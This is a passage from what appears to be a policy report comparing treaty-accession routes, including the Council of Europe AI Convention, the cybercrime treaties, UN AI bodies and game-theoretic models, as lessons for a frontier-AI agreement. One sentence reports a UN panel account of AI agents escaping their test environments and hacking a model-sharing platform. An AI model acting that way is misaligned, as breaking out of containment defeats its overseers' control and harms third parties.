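The more likely cause is political pressure, backed by peer review. In 2009 governments reorganised the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes. Its assessors, who include officials from other members, check whether a jurisdiction's laws give its tax authority access to the relevant information, whether the jurisdiction has agreements to share it with the partners that need it, and whether it answers their requests. The Forum publishes a rating, from compliant to non-compliant. It also reviews financial centres that have not joined, and a bad rating can help put a country on a blacklist.

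Jurisdictions could also satisfy the reviews by signing bilateral agreements instead of joining the convention, and in 2009 and 2010 many havens rushed to do so. But bilateral agreements are a slow way to connect a large group. Connecting every pair of $n$ jurisdictions takes $n(n-1)/2$ agreements, which is 4,950 for a hundred jurisdictions, while a convention needs only a hundred accessions. Each new party also makes the convention more useful to the next, since it adds another partner. The convention's advantage grew after 2013, when the G20 backed the automatic yearly exchange of bank account data, most of which now takes place under the convention.

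It seems that pressure made states want an agreement and that the convention let many of them get one quickly. Without that pressure, the convention would probably have grown about as slowly as Convention 108, even with the 2010 protocol. If governments had faced the same pressure but had no open convention to join, they would probably have built a patchwork of bilateral deals, with gaps for money to escape through.

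The United States remains a large gap in this success. It was a party to the original convention and signed the 2010 protocol, but had not ratified the protocol by 2025. It gets much of the information it wants about its own taxpayers through a domestic law and bilateral agreements. A state with enough power can get the benefits of cooperation on its own terms, so even a treaty with 150 participants gives it little extra reason to accept common terms.

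### The Water Convention and its first African parties

The Water Convention comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body whose members also include the United States, Canada and the Central Asian states. It opened for signature in Helsinki in March 1992 and entered into force in 1996. Its parties must prevent and reduce the harm they cause their neighbours through shared waters, and parties that share a river or lake must make agreements and set up joint bodies to manage it.

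Opening the treaty took more than twelve years. In November 2003 the parties adopted an amendment that let any member of the United Nations join with the approval of the parties' regular meeting. The amendment entered into force in February 2013, but the parties could not consider an outsider's request until every state that had been a party in November 2003 had accepted the change. One slow ratification could therefore delay every outsider. Outsiders could join only from March 2016, once the last acceptance had taken effect. The parties had removed another obstacle in 2012 by agreeing to treat future requests as approved in advance.

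Chad became the first African party in February 2018, and Senegal became the second that August. Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Togo, Cameroon and Nigeria joined over the next five years. Iraq and Panama acceded in 2023 and Bangladesh in 2025. By mid-2025, about fifteen parties were from outside the UNECE region, most of them in Africa. Countries outside the region have joined at a rate of between one and two a year since the treaty opened to them, compared with about one every five years for Convention 108 and four or five a year for the tax convention.

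The Water Convention is the most encouraging case for a treaty without much power behind it, because African countries joined it without any threat of sanctions. UNECE and donor governments helped candidates prepare, and shared waters gave them a practical reason to join. Chad, Cameroon and Nigeria border Lake Chad, and Ghana and Togo share the Volta basin, so each benefits directly when its neighbours accept the same rules.

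A downstream state gains from a treaty on shared rivers only if the state upstream also joins. Much of Iraq's water comes down the Tigris and the Euphrates from Türkiye, which is not a party, so Iraq's accession places no duty on Türkiye. China, where several of Asia's largest rivers rise, has not joined either. An upstream state that joined would accept most of the restrictions, mainly for the protection of the states below it.

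Countries that host frontier AI developers are in a somewhat similar position. They would have to regulate their own companies partly to benefit people elsewhere, and the countries most eager for a treaty may be those with no such companies to regulate. The comparison has limits, because a stolen or uncontrolled model could harm the country that produced it as easily as any other, whereas river pollution does not flow back to the countries upstream.

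### The Oviedo Convention, which no outsider joined

Looking only at these three treaties would give too optimistic a picture, because all of them attracted some outsiders. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, on human rights in biology and medicine, helps correct this. It covers consent to treatment, genetic testing, medical research and organ donation. Like the AI Convention, it concerns a fast-moving technology and grew out of human rights law, and the two have very similar rules on joining. Non-member states that helped draft the Oviedo Convention could sign it, and others could accede, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention for the protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (2015).

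The Oviedo Convention opened for signature in April 1997 and entered into force in December 1999. Overheid.nl's *Convention for the protection of human rights and dignity* lists 31 parties, all Council of Europe members. No non-member has signed, although Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the Holy See helped negotiate the text and could have signed without an invitation.

The members themselves disagreed about the rules. Six, including Italy and Poland, signed but never ratified, and nine never signed. In Germany, critics objected that the treaty allows research, under strict conditions, on people who cannot consent. Most ethicists and legal experts reject the more sweeping criticism, according to *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* by the German bioethics centre DRZE. Germany has still not joined. Britain allows scientists to create embryos for research, which the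 treaty forbids.

Precise rules caused disagreement even among the parties. Article 20 lets doctors take regenerative tissue, such as bone marrow, from a person unable to consent only if the recipient is a brother or sister. Seven parties entered reservations on this article. Norway wanted to allow donations to a parent or child, and France wanted to allow them to cousins, aunts and uncles as well. The AI Convention has avoided such disputes because it contains few precise rules. A security protocol with exact requirements could cause them immediately.

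### How outsiders can join the AI Convention

The AI Convention, which the Council of Europe announced as the "first ever global treaty on AI", sets different joining terms for different non-member states. The eleven that took part in drafting can sign and ratify at any time. Under Article 31, all others must wait until the treaty is in force and then obtain an invitation.

The Council of Europe's Treaty Office describes the procedure:

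1. The state's foreign minister or a diplomat normally writes to the Secretary General to ask for an invitation.
2. The secretariat consults all 46 member states, whether or not they are parties, and any parties that are not members.
3. A group of legal rapporteurs examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers.
4. If the parties agree unanimously, the Committee can issue an invitation, which is valid for five years.
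5. The state deposits its instrument of accession, and the treaty binds it after a little over three months.

In the Committee, an invitation needs two thirds of the votes cast, a majority of all 46 members, and the vote of every party with a seat. If Kenya applied when the only parties were the EU, Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Switzerland, any of the five could block it. The EU has no vote in the Committee, but it could withhold its consent as a party. If the United States later ratified, it too could block any subsequent applicant, including China.

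A veto need not keep membership small. The tax convention also requires its parties to agree on outside applicants, and it grew quickly because they wanted every country to join. The parties to the AI Convention may be more selective. Its preamble refers to extending cooperation to states that "share the same values", wording that a party could cite to justify rejecting a rival.

Timing is a more certain problem. As of December 2026, the treaty could realistically enter into force in April 2027 at the earliest. If it did, and new applicants took about two years to join, as most did with Convention 108, the first would join in 2029.

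### What would draw them in

Even when a treaty is open to outside states, they need a reason to join, and the AI Convention offers few. It has no counterpart to the Global Forum, which rated financial centres whether or not they had joined. Only parties have to report on what they do, and no group of large economies has told non-parties to join.

Joining the Council of Europe treaty also brings states little that they could not get as outsiders. Article 25 encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with the treaty and to include them in exchanges of information about AI risks. This is sensible if the aim is to spread good practice, but it gives states less reason to join. The tax convention gives them more reason, because a tax authority outside it cannot use it to request a suspect's bank records.

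The AI Convention is easier to join than Oviedo because a state can often keep its existing laws. Five non-member states signed it within a year of its opening, while Oviedo has attracted none in nearly thirty years. Letting states keep their laws may bring in more signatures, but it also means that each signature changes less.

Being excluded from the drafting could also discourage states from joining. Okolo and Raji warn that rich countries' AI rules are gaining momentum without most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They note that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy sorts risks differently from EU law, with separate categories for environmental harm and for threats to African values. A government with its own framework has less need for a European one. Still, five of Convention 108's eight parties from outside Europe are African, as are most of the Water Convention's newcomers, and none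 of these countries wrote the original texts. A practical benefit therefore seems able to overcome the handicap of exclusion.

On this record, the AI Convention is more likely to grow as Convention 108 did than as the tax convention did. It would gradually gain willing states, but few that are important to frontier AI. That could change if major economies started reviewing how every country with advanced AI protects it, or if members shared something valuable only with each other, such as early warnings about attacks on developers. Either change would need a clearer standard than the treaty now contains.

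Uruguay's signature on 2 September 2025 is the best early sign that the treaty can reach beyond its usual circle of countries. Uruguay was the first Latin American signatory and the seventeenth overall, according to the Council of Europe (2025). But it had helped negotiate the text, so it signed under Article 30 and did not test the invitation procedure. It is also unusually willing to join Council of Europe treaties. In 2013 it became the first country outside Europe to accede to Convention 108, three years before the next one did, and it signed the convention's update on the day it opened.

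Uruguay had not ratified the AI Convention by October 2026, and the next four signatories after it were all members of the Council of Europe, according to the treaty's Dutch record. Signatures from Argentina and Mexico would be more telling. Both countries took part in the drafting and already belong to Convention 108, so they could sign without an invitation, but neither has done so.

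## Replacing a regional treaty with a United Nations one

Governments that dislike a regional treaty, or resent having had no part in writing it, can ask for a new one at the United Nations. Every state can then take part from the first session and join on equal terms. The regional text usually still shapes the result. Negotiators may use it as a draft, or its opponents may present the UN treaty as its replacement, and with cybercrime both happened. Three subjects have moved from a European treaty to a UN one in this way:

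| Subject | Regional treaty (parties) | UN treaty | States agreed to negotiate | Adopted | In force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent pollutants | UNECE protocol, 1998 (fewer than 40) | Stockholm Convention | February 1997 | May 2001 | May 2004 | 186 |
| Doping in sport | Council of Europe convention, 1989 (about 50) | UNESCO convention | October 2003 | October 2005 | February 2007 | More than 190 |
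| Cybercrime | Budapest Convention, 2001 (82) | UN Convention against Cybercrime | December 2019 | December 2024 | Not by December 2026 | None yet |

The pollutant and doping treaties now bind nearly every state, which is more than any regional treaty opened to outside states has bound. But the rules changed in the move from regional to UN treaties, and some became weaker.

### Pollutants: more money and fewer numbers

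Persistent organic pollutants are chemicals, such as the pesticide DDT, that break down slowly, build up in animals and people, and travel long distances on wind and water. Some of the pollutants that reached the Arctic came from other continents, so a treaty among northern states could not fully protect even its own members. UNECE's members signed their protocol in Aarhus, Denmark, on 24 June 1998. Talks on a worldwide treaty opened in Montreal five days later.

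The negotiators of the Stockholm Convention kept the Aarhus protocol's three lists, which cover chemicals to ban, chemicals to restrict, and by-products whose release parties must reduce. The convention began with twelve of the protocol's sixteen substances, and its parties added three of the other four in 2009.

The rules on by-products lost most of their precision. Under the Aarhus protocol, a large new incinerator for household waste may emit no more than 0.1 nanograms of dioxins per cubic metre of exhaust gas, unless the country achieves an equivalent reduction in another way. The Stockholm Convention contains no such figure. Each party has to write an action plan and, for the most important new sources, require the "best available techniques". Inspectors can check the Aarhus limit by measuring an incinerator's exhaust, but they could disagree about whether its technique is the best available.

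In exchange, the worldwide treaty requires rich parties to provide "new and additional" money to help developing countries meet the costs. It states that how much those countries do will depend on how much the richer ones pay. The Aarhus protocol set up no such fund. The worldwide treaty also let countries that still needed DDT against malaria register to keep using it. The protocol had a health exception too, but its members had little malaria, so it mattered much less to them.

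The United States signed the Stockholm Convention in 2001 and has never ratified it.

### Doping: nearly every state, but little checking

The Council of Europe's 1989 Anti-Doping Convention obliges governments to restrict the supply of banned drugs, support testing, and make public funding for sports bodies depend on their anti-doping rules. A few states outside Europe joined, including Australia and Canada.

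The creation of the World Anti-Doping Agency in 1999 changed the situation. Four years later the agency issued a code with one set of rules for athletes in every sport. Governments could not become parties to the code, because the agency is a private foundation, so they wanted a treaty that would commit them to supporting it. They chose UNESCO as the forum. The UNESCO convention credits the European treaty in its preamble and repeats most of the duties that treaty places on governments. It also commits the parties to the principles of the code, though the code itself is not part of the convention.

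Joining required little of governments, and those that stayed out could lose the chance to host the Olympic Games. From 2009, the code required the International Olympic Committee to accept bids only from countries whose governments had joined. China and the United States are both parties.

Supervision was lighter under the UNESCO treaty. The European treaty lets a monitoring group send experts to see how a country carries out its commitments, whereas UNESCO mostly relied on reports that governments filed about themselves every two years. Russia was a party to both treaties when its officials ran a large doping scheme, which included swapping athletes' urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Whistleblowers, journalists and investigators hired by the anti-doping agency exposed the scheme, and sports bodies imposed the penalties. Neither treaty stopped a government that was determined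 to cheat, even though the UNESCO treaty had almost every state in the world as a member.

### Cybercrime: the Budapest Convention and Russia's objection

The pollutant and doping talks built on regional treaties that few governments opposed. The talks on cybercrime began as an attempt to replace one.

The Budapest Convention requires its parties to outlaw acts such as hacking, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with each other's investigations. It opened for signature in November 2001. By August 2026 it had 82 parties, including Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. At least 36 of the 82 must be from outside the Council of Europe, while Convention 108 has eight such parties. Countries outside Europe probably join because their police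 then get help from the United States, where many of the large internet companies keep their records.

China, India and Russia never joined the Budapest Convention, and Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, conclude that it will never be universal, however many other states join. Some developing countries regard it as a European treaty that gives too little weight to sovereignty. South Africa helped negotiate it and signed it, but decided against ratifying it.

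Russia's stated objection was to Article 32, which lets police in one member country look at data stored in another without asking its government, if the data are public or if a person with the legal authority to disclose them agrees. From 2004 Russia campaigned against the article as a threat to sovereignty. In the online legal journal Just Security, Alexander Seger replies that justice ministers of the G8 (the large industrial economies and Russia) had already agreed to the provision at a meeting in Moscow in 1999. He argues that Russia really wanted a treaty that would give governments control over information, and had little interest in cooperating against cybercrime. Seger is hardly neutral, since he used to run the secretariat of the Budapest Convention's committee, but the offences that Russia later asked the UN to add, such as "extremism-related" ones, fit his account.

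Russia lobbied unsuccessfully for a worldwide treaty at a UN crime congress in Brazil in 2010. An expert group then met seven times over ten years but never agreed on whether a treaty was needed. Russia needed a forum where Western governments could not block the proposal, so it turned to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and European countries against.

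### What the UN text kept and added

Western governments lost the vote but took part in the talks and shaped most of the result. According to Just Security, the negotiators copied the core of the UN convention (its offences, police powers and rules on cooperation) from the Budapest Convention and rejected most of what Russia proposed. They also borrowed from African, Arab and post-Soviet regional agreements, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Even the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh has circulated a document that describes the main norms of the Budapest Convention as "reproduced or improved".

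The UN text has no equivalent of Budapest's Article 32 and lacks the newer tools for obtaining data across borders that the Budapest parties agreed in a 2022 protocol. It covers crimes that Budapest does not, including laundering the proceeds of cybercrime, grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. It also contains a human rights clause, Article 6, under which nobody may interpret the treaty as permitting the suppression of free expression and other basic freedoms. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo found no such clause in earlier UN treaties on crime.

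The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the convention had 96 signatories by 4 December 2026. Russia and China signed on the first day, and India followed in September 2026. Moving to the UN has so far gained the signatures of the three large countries missing from the Budapest Convention, but not that of the United States, which is a party to Budapest.

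Few signatories have ratified the treaty. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three opted out of the clause that would let another party take them to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar also declared that it is not bound by the three articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because it considers them contrary to Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. Russia also plans to attach reservations.

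Competition from the UN treaty seems to have helped the older Budapest Convention. More than ten countries, including Brazil and Nigeria, joined the convention during the UN talks.

### The human rights objection, and the reply to it

On the eve of the signing ceremony, a group of civil society organisations urged governments not to sign. In epicenter.works' *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), they warned that the treaty would make cross-border human rights abuses easier, because it obliges states to establish broad electronic surveillance powers and use them on one another's behalf.

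An example illustrates their concern. The treaty covers the sharing of electronic evidence about any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country sets its own sentences, so a government could punish insults to the president with five years in prison. If a critic who had fled abroad posted such an insult, that government could ask the country where the critic now lives for the account records. The other country may refuse if it believes the purpose is political persecution, but its own officials decide whether to do so, and two governments that jail their critics have little reason to refuse each other's requests.

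Article 6 might not help much here, because it requires parties to act consistently with their obligations under international human rights law, and those obligations differ between countries. China, for example, is not a party to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The UN's human rights office wanted Article 6 to name that treaty, and business groups warned that countries would apply the clause unevenly.

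The Budapest Convention is no narrower than the UN convention here, since its parties can use it to collect electronic evidence of any crime. But a country outside the Council of Europe can join Budapest only after a review of its laws and safeguards, and any existing party can block it. The UN convention is open to every UN member without review. The same police power is therefore more dangerous in the universal treaty than in the regional one, even where the wording is nearly identical.

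Defenders of the UN convention reply that a treaty among countries that trust each other leaves out many of the places from which criminals operate. Only the UN includes every government. Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the convention a historic step towards a safer digital world when he spoke in Hanoi. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that developing countries are often badly equipped to absorb the costs of cybercrime. Many of them had no part in writing the Budapest Convention and could see the UN talks as their first chance to influence the rules.

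The reply is strongest for countries that want to cooperate but had no treaty they were willing to join. It does little about governments that find hackers useful, which are the hardest case, because signing a treaty does not make them investigate those hackers. Seger, who calls Russia the largest source of cybercrime, thinks the convention is unlikely to make it act against its own criminals.

The UN convention's text may also change. To get an agreement in 2024, governments promised to negotiate a protocol that could add more crimes, and they will meet in January 2027 to consider it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals. Russia wants to add extremism, public disorder and a catch-all for other harmful acts. China's list includes spreading false information with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand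 want proof that existing law leaves a gap before anyone creates a new offence. Governments can reintroduce a proposal that failed at the UN, and its opponents then have to defeat it again.

A universal AI treaty would raise the same problem of trust. A duty to tell all other parties how attackers broke into a developer's systems would help a dozen allies defend themselves, but among 190 states it might give a working method to the government behind the attack. Drafters could limit what parties have to share, but the treaty would then be less useful to the parties that do trust each other.

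### The UN's work on AI

No UN body has begun to negotiate a treaty on civilian AI. By the end of 2026, the UN had a panel to collect evidence and a forum to discuss it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It presented its first report in July 2026. One of its main arguments is that governments need evidence to regulate AI, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Even so, the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations. They thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

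Their caution is understandable, because governments that disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy may still accept a common account of the facts, and they would be quicker to reject one that came with instructions. The panel has also described specific dangers. In September it published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a security standard has to specify how much protection is enough, and the panel has left that decision to others.

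The obvious place to discuss a UN treaty is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres opened the meeting and asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). This is close to asking for a security standard, but he proposed neither a level of security nor a procedure for agreeing on one. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its current mandate ends.

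### What developing countries want

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Most groups of contributors ranked safety first. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means help with the skills, data, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. The ranking does not separate rich governments from poor ones or measure how strongly contributors held their preferences. Still, most UN members are developing countries, and the result fits what many of them have asked for elsewhere.

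Their reasons are easy to understand. Okolo and Raji report that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries and 37 percent in Africa use the internet, against a world average of 67 percent. Most of the world's research institutions could never afford to train a leading model, and the United States alone has almost half of all data centres. The African Union's AI strategy therefore emphasises infrastructure, skills and research. A finance minister who has to choose between connecting schools and preparing for the theft of a model that somebody else built will choose the schools.

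Capacity and safety overlap. A country without experts or computing power cannot test the AI systems that its hospitals and banks buy from abroad. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has argued that a state cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026, in Chinese). Funding national testing centres would serve both aims, but funding cheap computing power, which developing countries also want, would do much less for safety.

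The Stockholm Convention suggests a bargain in which rich countries pay and poor ones accept the rules. I think this bargain would be harder to strike over frontier AI.

The money in the Stockholm Convention bought cuts in pollution that rich countries needed, because farmers and factories in developing countries used and released the pollutants themselves. But almost no developing country could train a frontier model in 2026. The panel found that the United States and China had about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Money for the rest of the world might therefore win signatures for an AI treaty without changing the conduct that creates most of the present risk. The money would do more to reduce risk as the ability to build dangerous models spreads, which is an argument for making the deal before that happens.

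### The call from Bridgetown

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where the American representative warned against any drift "toward global governance".

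On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes and other groups. At the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and urged states to develop it within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He wanted countries to share an understanding of new risks, evaluate powerful systems in credible and comparable ways, and be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

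The Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit's statement, calls on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

A year would be very fast for a treaty. The doping convention took two years from the decision to negotiate to the adoption of a text, the Stockholm Convention more than four, and the cybercrime convention five. Each then took longer to enter into force. States could meet the deadline with a non-binding framework, which would fail the test of legal force but could still settle common terms and a format for reporting incidents. Guterres cannot start negotiations himself, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica's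 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to persuade the member states.

### Why the autonomous weapons talks produced no treaty mandate

Two days before the Bridgetown summit, a UN conference in Geneva ended without agreement to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The treaty's members had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

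Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

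The convention's members decide by consensus, without a vote. In practice, a text passes only if no state objects, so 98 supporters cannot override one opponent. If the talks collapse, a state that wants no new rules loses nothing, while the states that want them get no mandate. The supporters therefore have a reason to keep making concessions until the last objector is satisfied.

Russia had already stalled the conference on its opening day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the rest of the week for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates international law and wanted a binding treaty:

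- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon, the text on the screen offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- During the night it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
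- At about two in the morning, the text still said "negotiate" and still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The conference left an expert group with a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether it should be binding, and any one of them can again refuse. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear mandate for binding rules.

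Delegates to the cybercrime talks were supposed to seek consensus, but if they failed, two thirds of those voting could decide. In the final session Iran, with Russia's support, forced seven votes to try to remove human rights safeguards, and only about twenty countries sided with it each time. Under the weapons convention's rule, Iran could have blocked the whole text until the safeguards were removed.

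Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could now ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, as Russia did over cybercrime, and so could governments that want a treaty on frontier AI. Majority voting would stop opponents from blocking the text, but it cannot make them join. In July 2017, 122 states voted at a UN conference to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty has been in force since 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

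## Trade limits, funding and blacklists: how outsiders are brought in

Outvoting the nuclear-armed states gave them no reason to join a ban on their weapons. Supporters of an agreement can try to give outsiders a reason to join by cutting trade with them, paying them, or publishing a list of countries that banks should be wary of. These methods helped spread rules on ozone-destroying chemicals, money laundering and bank safety to most of the world. They work much better on some states than on others, and the economics of staying out explains much of the difference.

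### Why states stay out of agreements that would benefit them

No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), looks for self-enforcing agreements, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

The simplest version of the model has $N$ identical states, and each can either act or do nothing. Acting costs a state $c$ and gives a benefit of $b$ to every state in the world, including itself. No state can keep another from enjoying that benefit, as with a repaired ozone layer. The dilemma arises when

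$$b < c < Nb$$

Since $b < c < Nb$, no state gains by acting alone, but every state gains if they all act.

With 100 states, $b = 1$ and $c = 3.5$, each state gains 100 − 3.5 = 96.5 if all of them act. But a state that did nothing while the other 99 acted would get 99. Every state can reason this way, so without a treaty none of them acts and they all get zero.

A treaty helps a little. Barrett assumes that its members decide together and act only if that makes them better off as a group. When $k$ members act, each gets $kb - c$, so they need at least $c/b$ members, which is 3.5 here. The stable membership is $c/b$ rounded up to a whole number, which is four.

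Each of the four gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its gain as well. A fifth state would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 by staying out. So only four states join, the other 96 benefit without joining, and the world gains 386 out of a possible 9,650, or 4 percent.

Membership grows as the cost of acting rises. At a cost of 98.5, the stable number of members is 99, but even universal cooperation would then be worth only 1.5 to each state. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can attract nearly every state only when there is little to gain from it.

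One objection is that states deal with each other year after year, so they could agree that if any state ever stopped acting, all the others would stop forever. In theory, that threat could hold 100 states together. Barrett answers that nobody would believe it, because after one state left, the other 99 would still gain 95.5 each by carrying on and would rather overlook the departure than punish it. Later models do produce larger agreements, for example if states can commit themselves for long periods or if a breakdown would be slow and costly to repair.

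### Where the model fails

Real states differ enormously in frontier AI, and most have no leading developer to restrain. Barrett's model always allows full cooperation between two players, because either can end the deal by leaving. If the United States and China were the only states that mattered, the prospects would therefore look better than they do for 100 equal states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also says that no agreement is viable without both.

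The model also leaves out rivalry, since its states care about their own gains and not about who is ahead. A government that expects frontier AI to bring a lasting military advantage will count falling behind as a disadvantage of restraint, and that disadvantage could be large enough to rule out even a two-state deal.

Barrett also assumes that everyone can see who acts. If so, a penalty strong enough to stop a member from leaving openly will also stop it from cheating. A factory's chemical output is fairly visible, but a training run in a secret data centre may not be. If it isn't, a state could stay in the treaty, break the rules and avoid the penalty.

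Finally, each state's effort in the model adds the same benefit as the last one's, whereas a catastrophe may have a threshold. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) found that a threshold can make cooperation much easier. If states know exactly where it lies, and crossing it would be far worse than the effort of avoiding it, each wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs, so a treaty only has to coordinate them.

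He illustrates this with an experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players received €40 each and had to pay a combined €120 into a pot over ten rounds, or face a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had left. They could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett calculates that a treaty would have solved the problem. If one player refused to join, the other five could cut their total payment to €84, leaving the outsider to pay the remaining €36 or face the 90 percent risk. The outsider would do better to join and pay €20.

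The result depends on everyone knowing that the target is €120. When Barrett made the threshold uncertain, coordination normally collapsed, although uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference. AI seems to pose the harder problem of an uncertain threshold. Even people who agree that a sufficiently capable model could escape human control disagree about how capable it would have to be, so each developer can believe that its next model is still below the threshold.

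### How a penalty creates a tipping point

Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses $t$ for each member. When $k$ other states belong, staying out is worth $kb - tk$ and joining is worth $(k+1)b - c$. Joining pays once

$$k \ge \frac{c - b}{t}$$

With $t = 0.05$, the threshold is 2.5 / 0.05 = 50 members. Below 50, states are better off outside and the agreement shrinks. Above 50, each new member raises the penalty for those still outside until they all join. The restriction then costs nothing because nobody is left to penalise.

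Outsiders may hit back, however. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, worked out what happens when they impose equal restrictions on members. Joining then exposes a state to losses from everyone still outside. In the example the tipping point rises from 50 to 75:

| Other states already in | Value of staying out | Value of joining, no retaliation | Value of joining, with retaliation |
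|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.00 | 17.50 | 13.55 |
| 50 | 47.50 | 47.50 | 45.05 |
| 75 | 71.25 | 72.50 | 71.30 |
| 99 | 94.05 | 96.50 | 96.50 |

With retaliation, joining is always the better choice only if more than half of the other states join. A government that has no idea what the others will do is therefore safer staying out, even though every state would be better off if all joined.

A treaty can reduce this risk by taking effect only after enough states have ratified it to reach the tipping point. The first states to ratify then risk nothing, because the treaty binds them only once enough others have joined for membership to be worthwhile.

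Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on German students in groups of five, who could vote to make the benefits of trade depend on contributing to a common good. In some groups a single vote was enough. Others needed three or four votes, and whoever voted in favour then had to contribute. When trade was worth relatively little, all 20 groups under the one-vote rule tried the link and fewer than half made it work. Under the stricter rule only three quarters tried it, but those succeeded. When trade was worth more, 19 of 20 groups tried it under each rule. Fifteen succeeded where one vote was enough, and almost all did under the stricter rule. (Students playing for a few euros are a weak guide to governments, but the pattern fits the theory.)

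Paying states to join also lowers the tipping point. If each newcomer in the example received a grant of 1, joining would become worthwhile at 30 members instead of 50.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best evidence that such a design can work is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries negotiated it, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The OECD counted 163 ratifications ten years after the treaty's adoption.

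The Montreal Protocol bans parties from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-parties. A country that stayed out could not sell refrigerators containing CFCs to members or buy the chemicals from them, and its remaining market shrank with each new ratification. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that outsiders believed the threat because carrying it out would have benefited members by keeping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. By his account, members never had to impose the ban.

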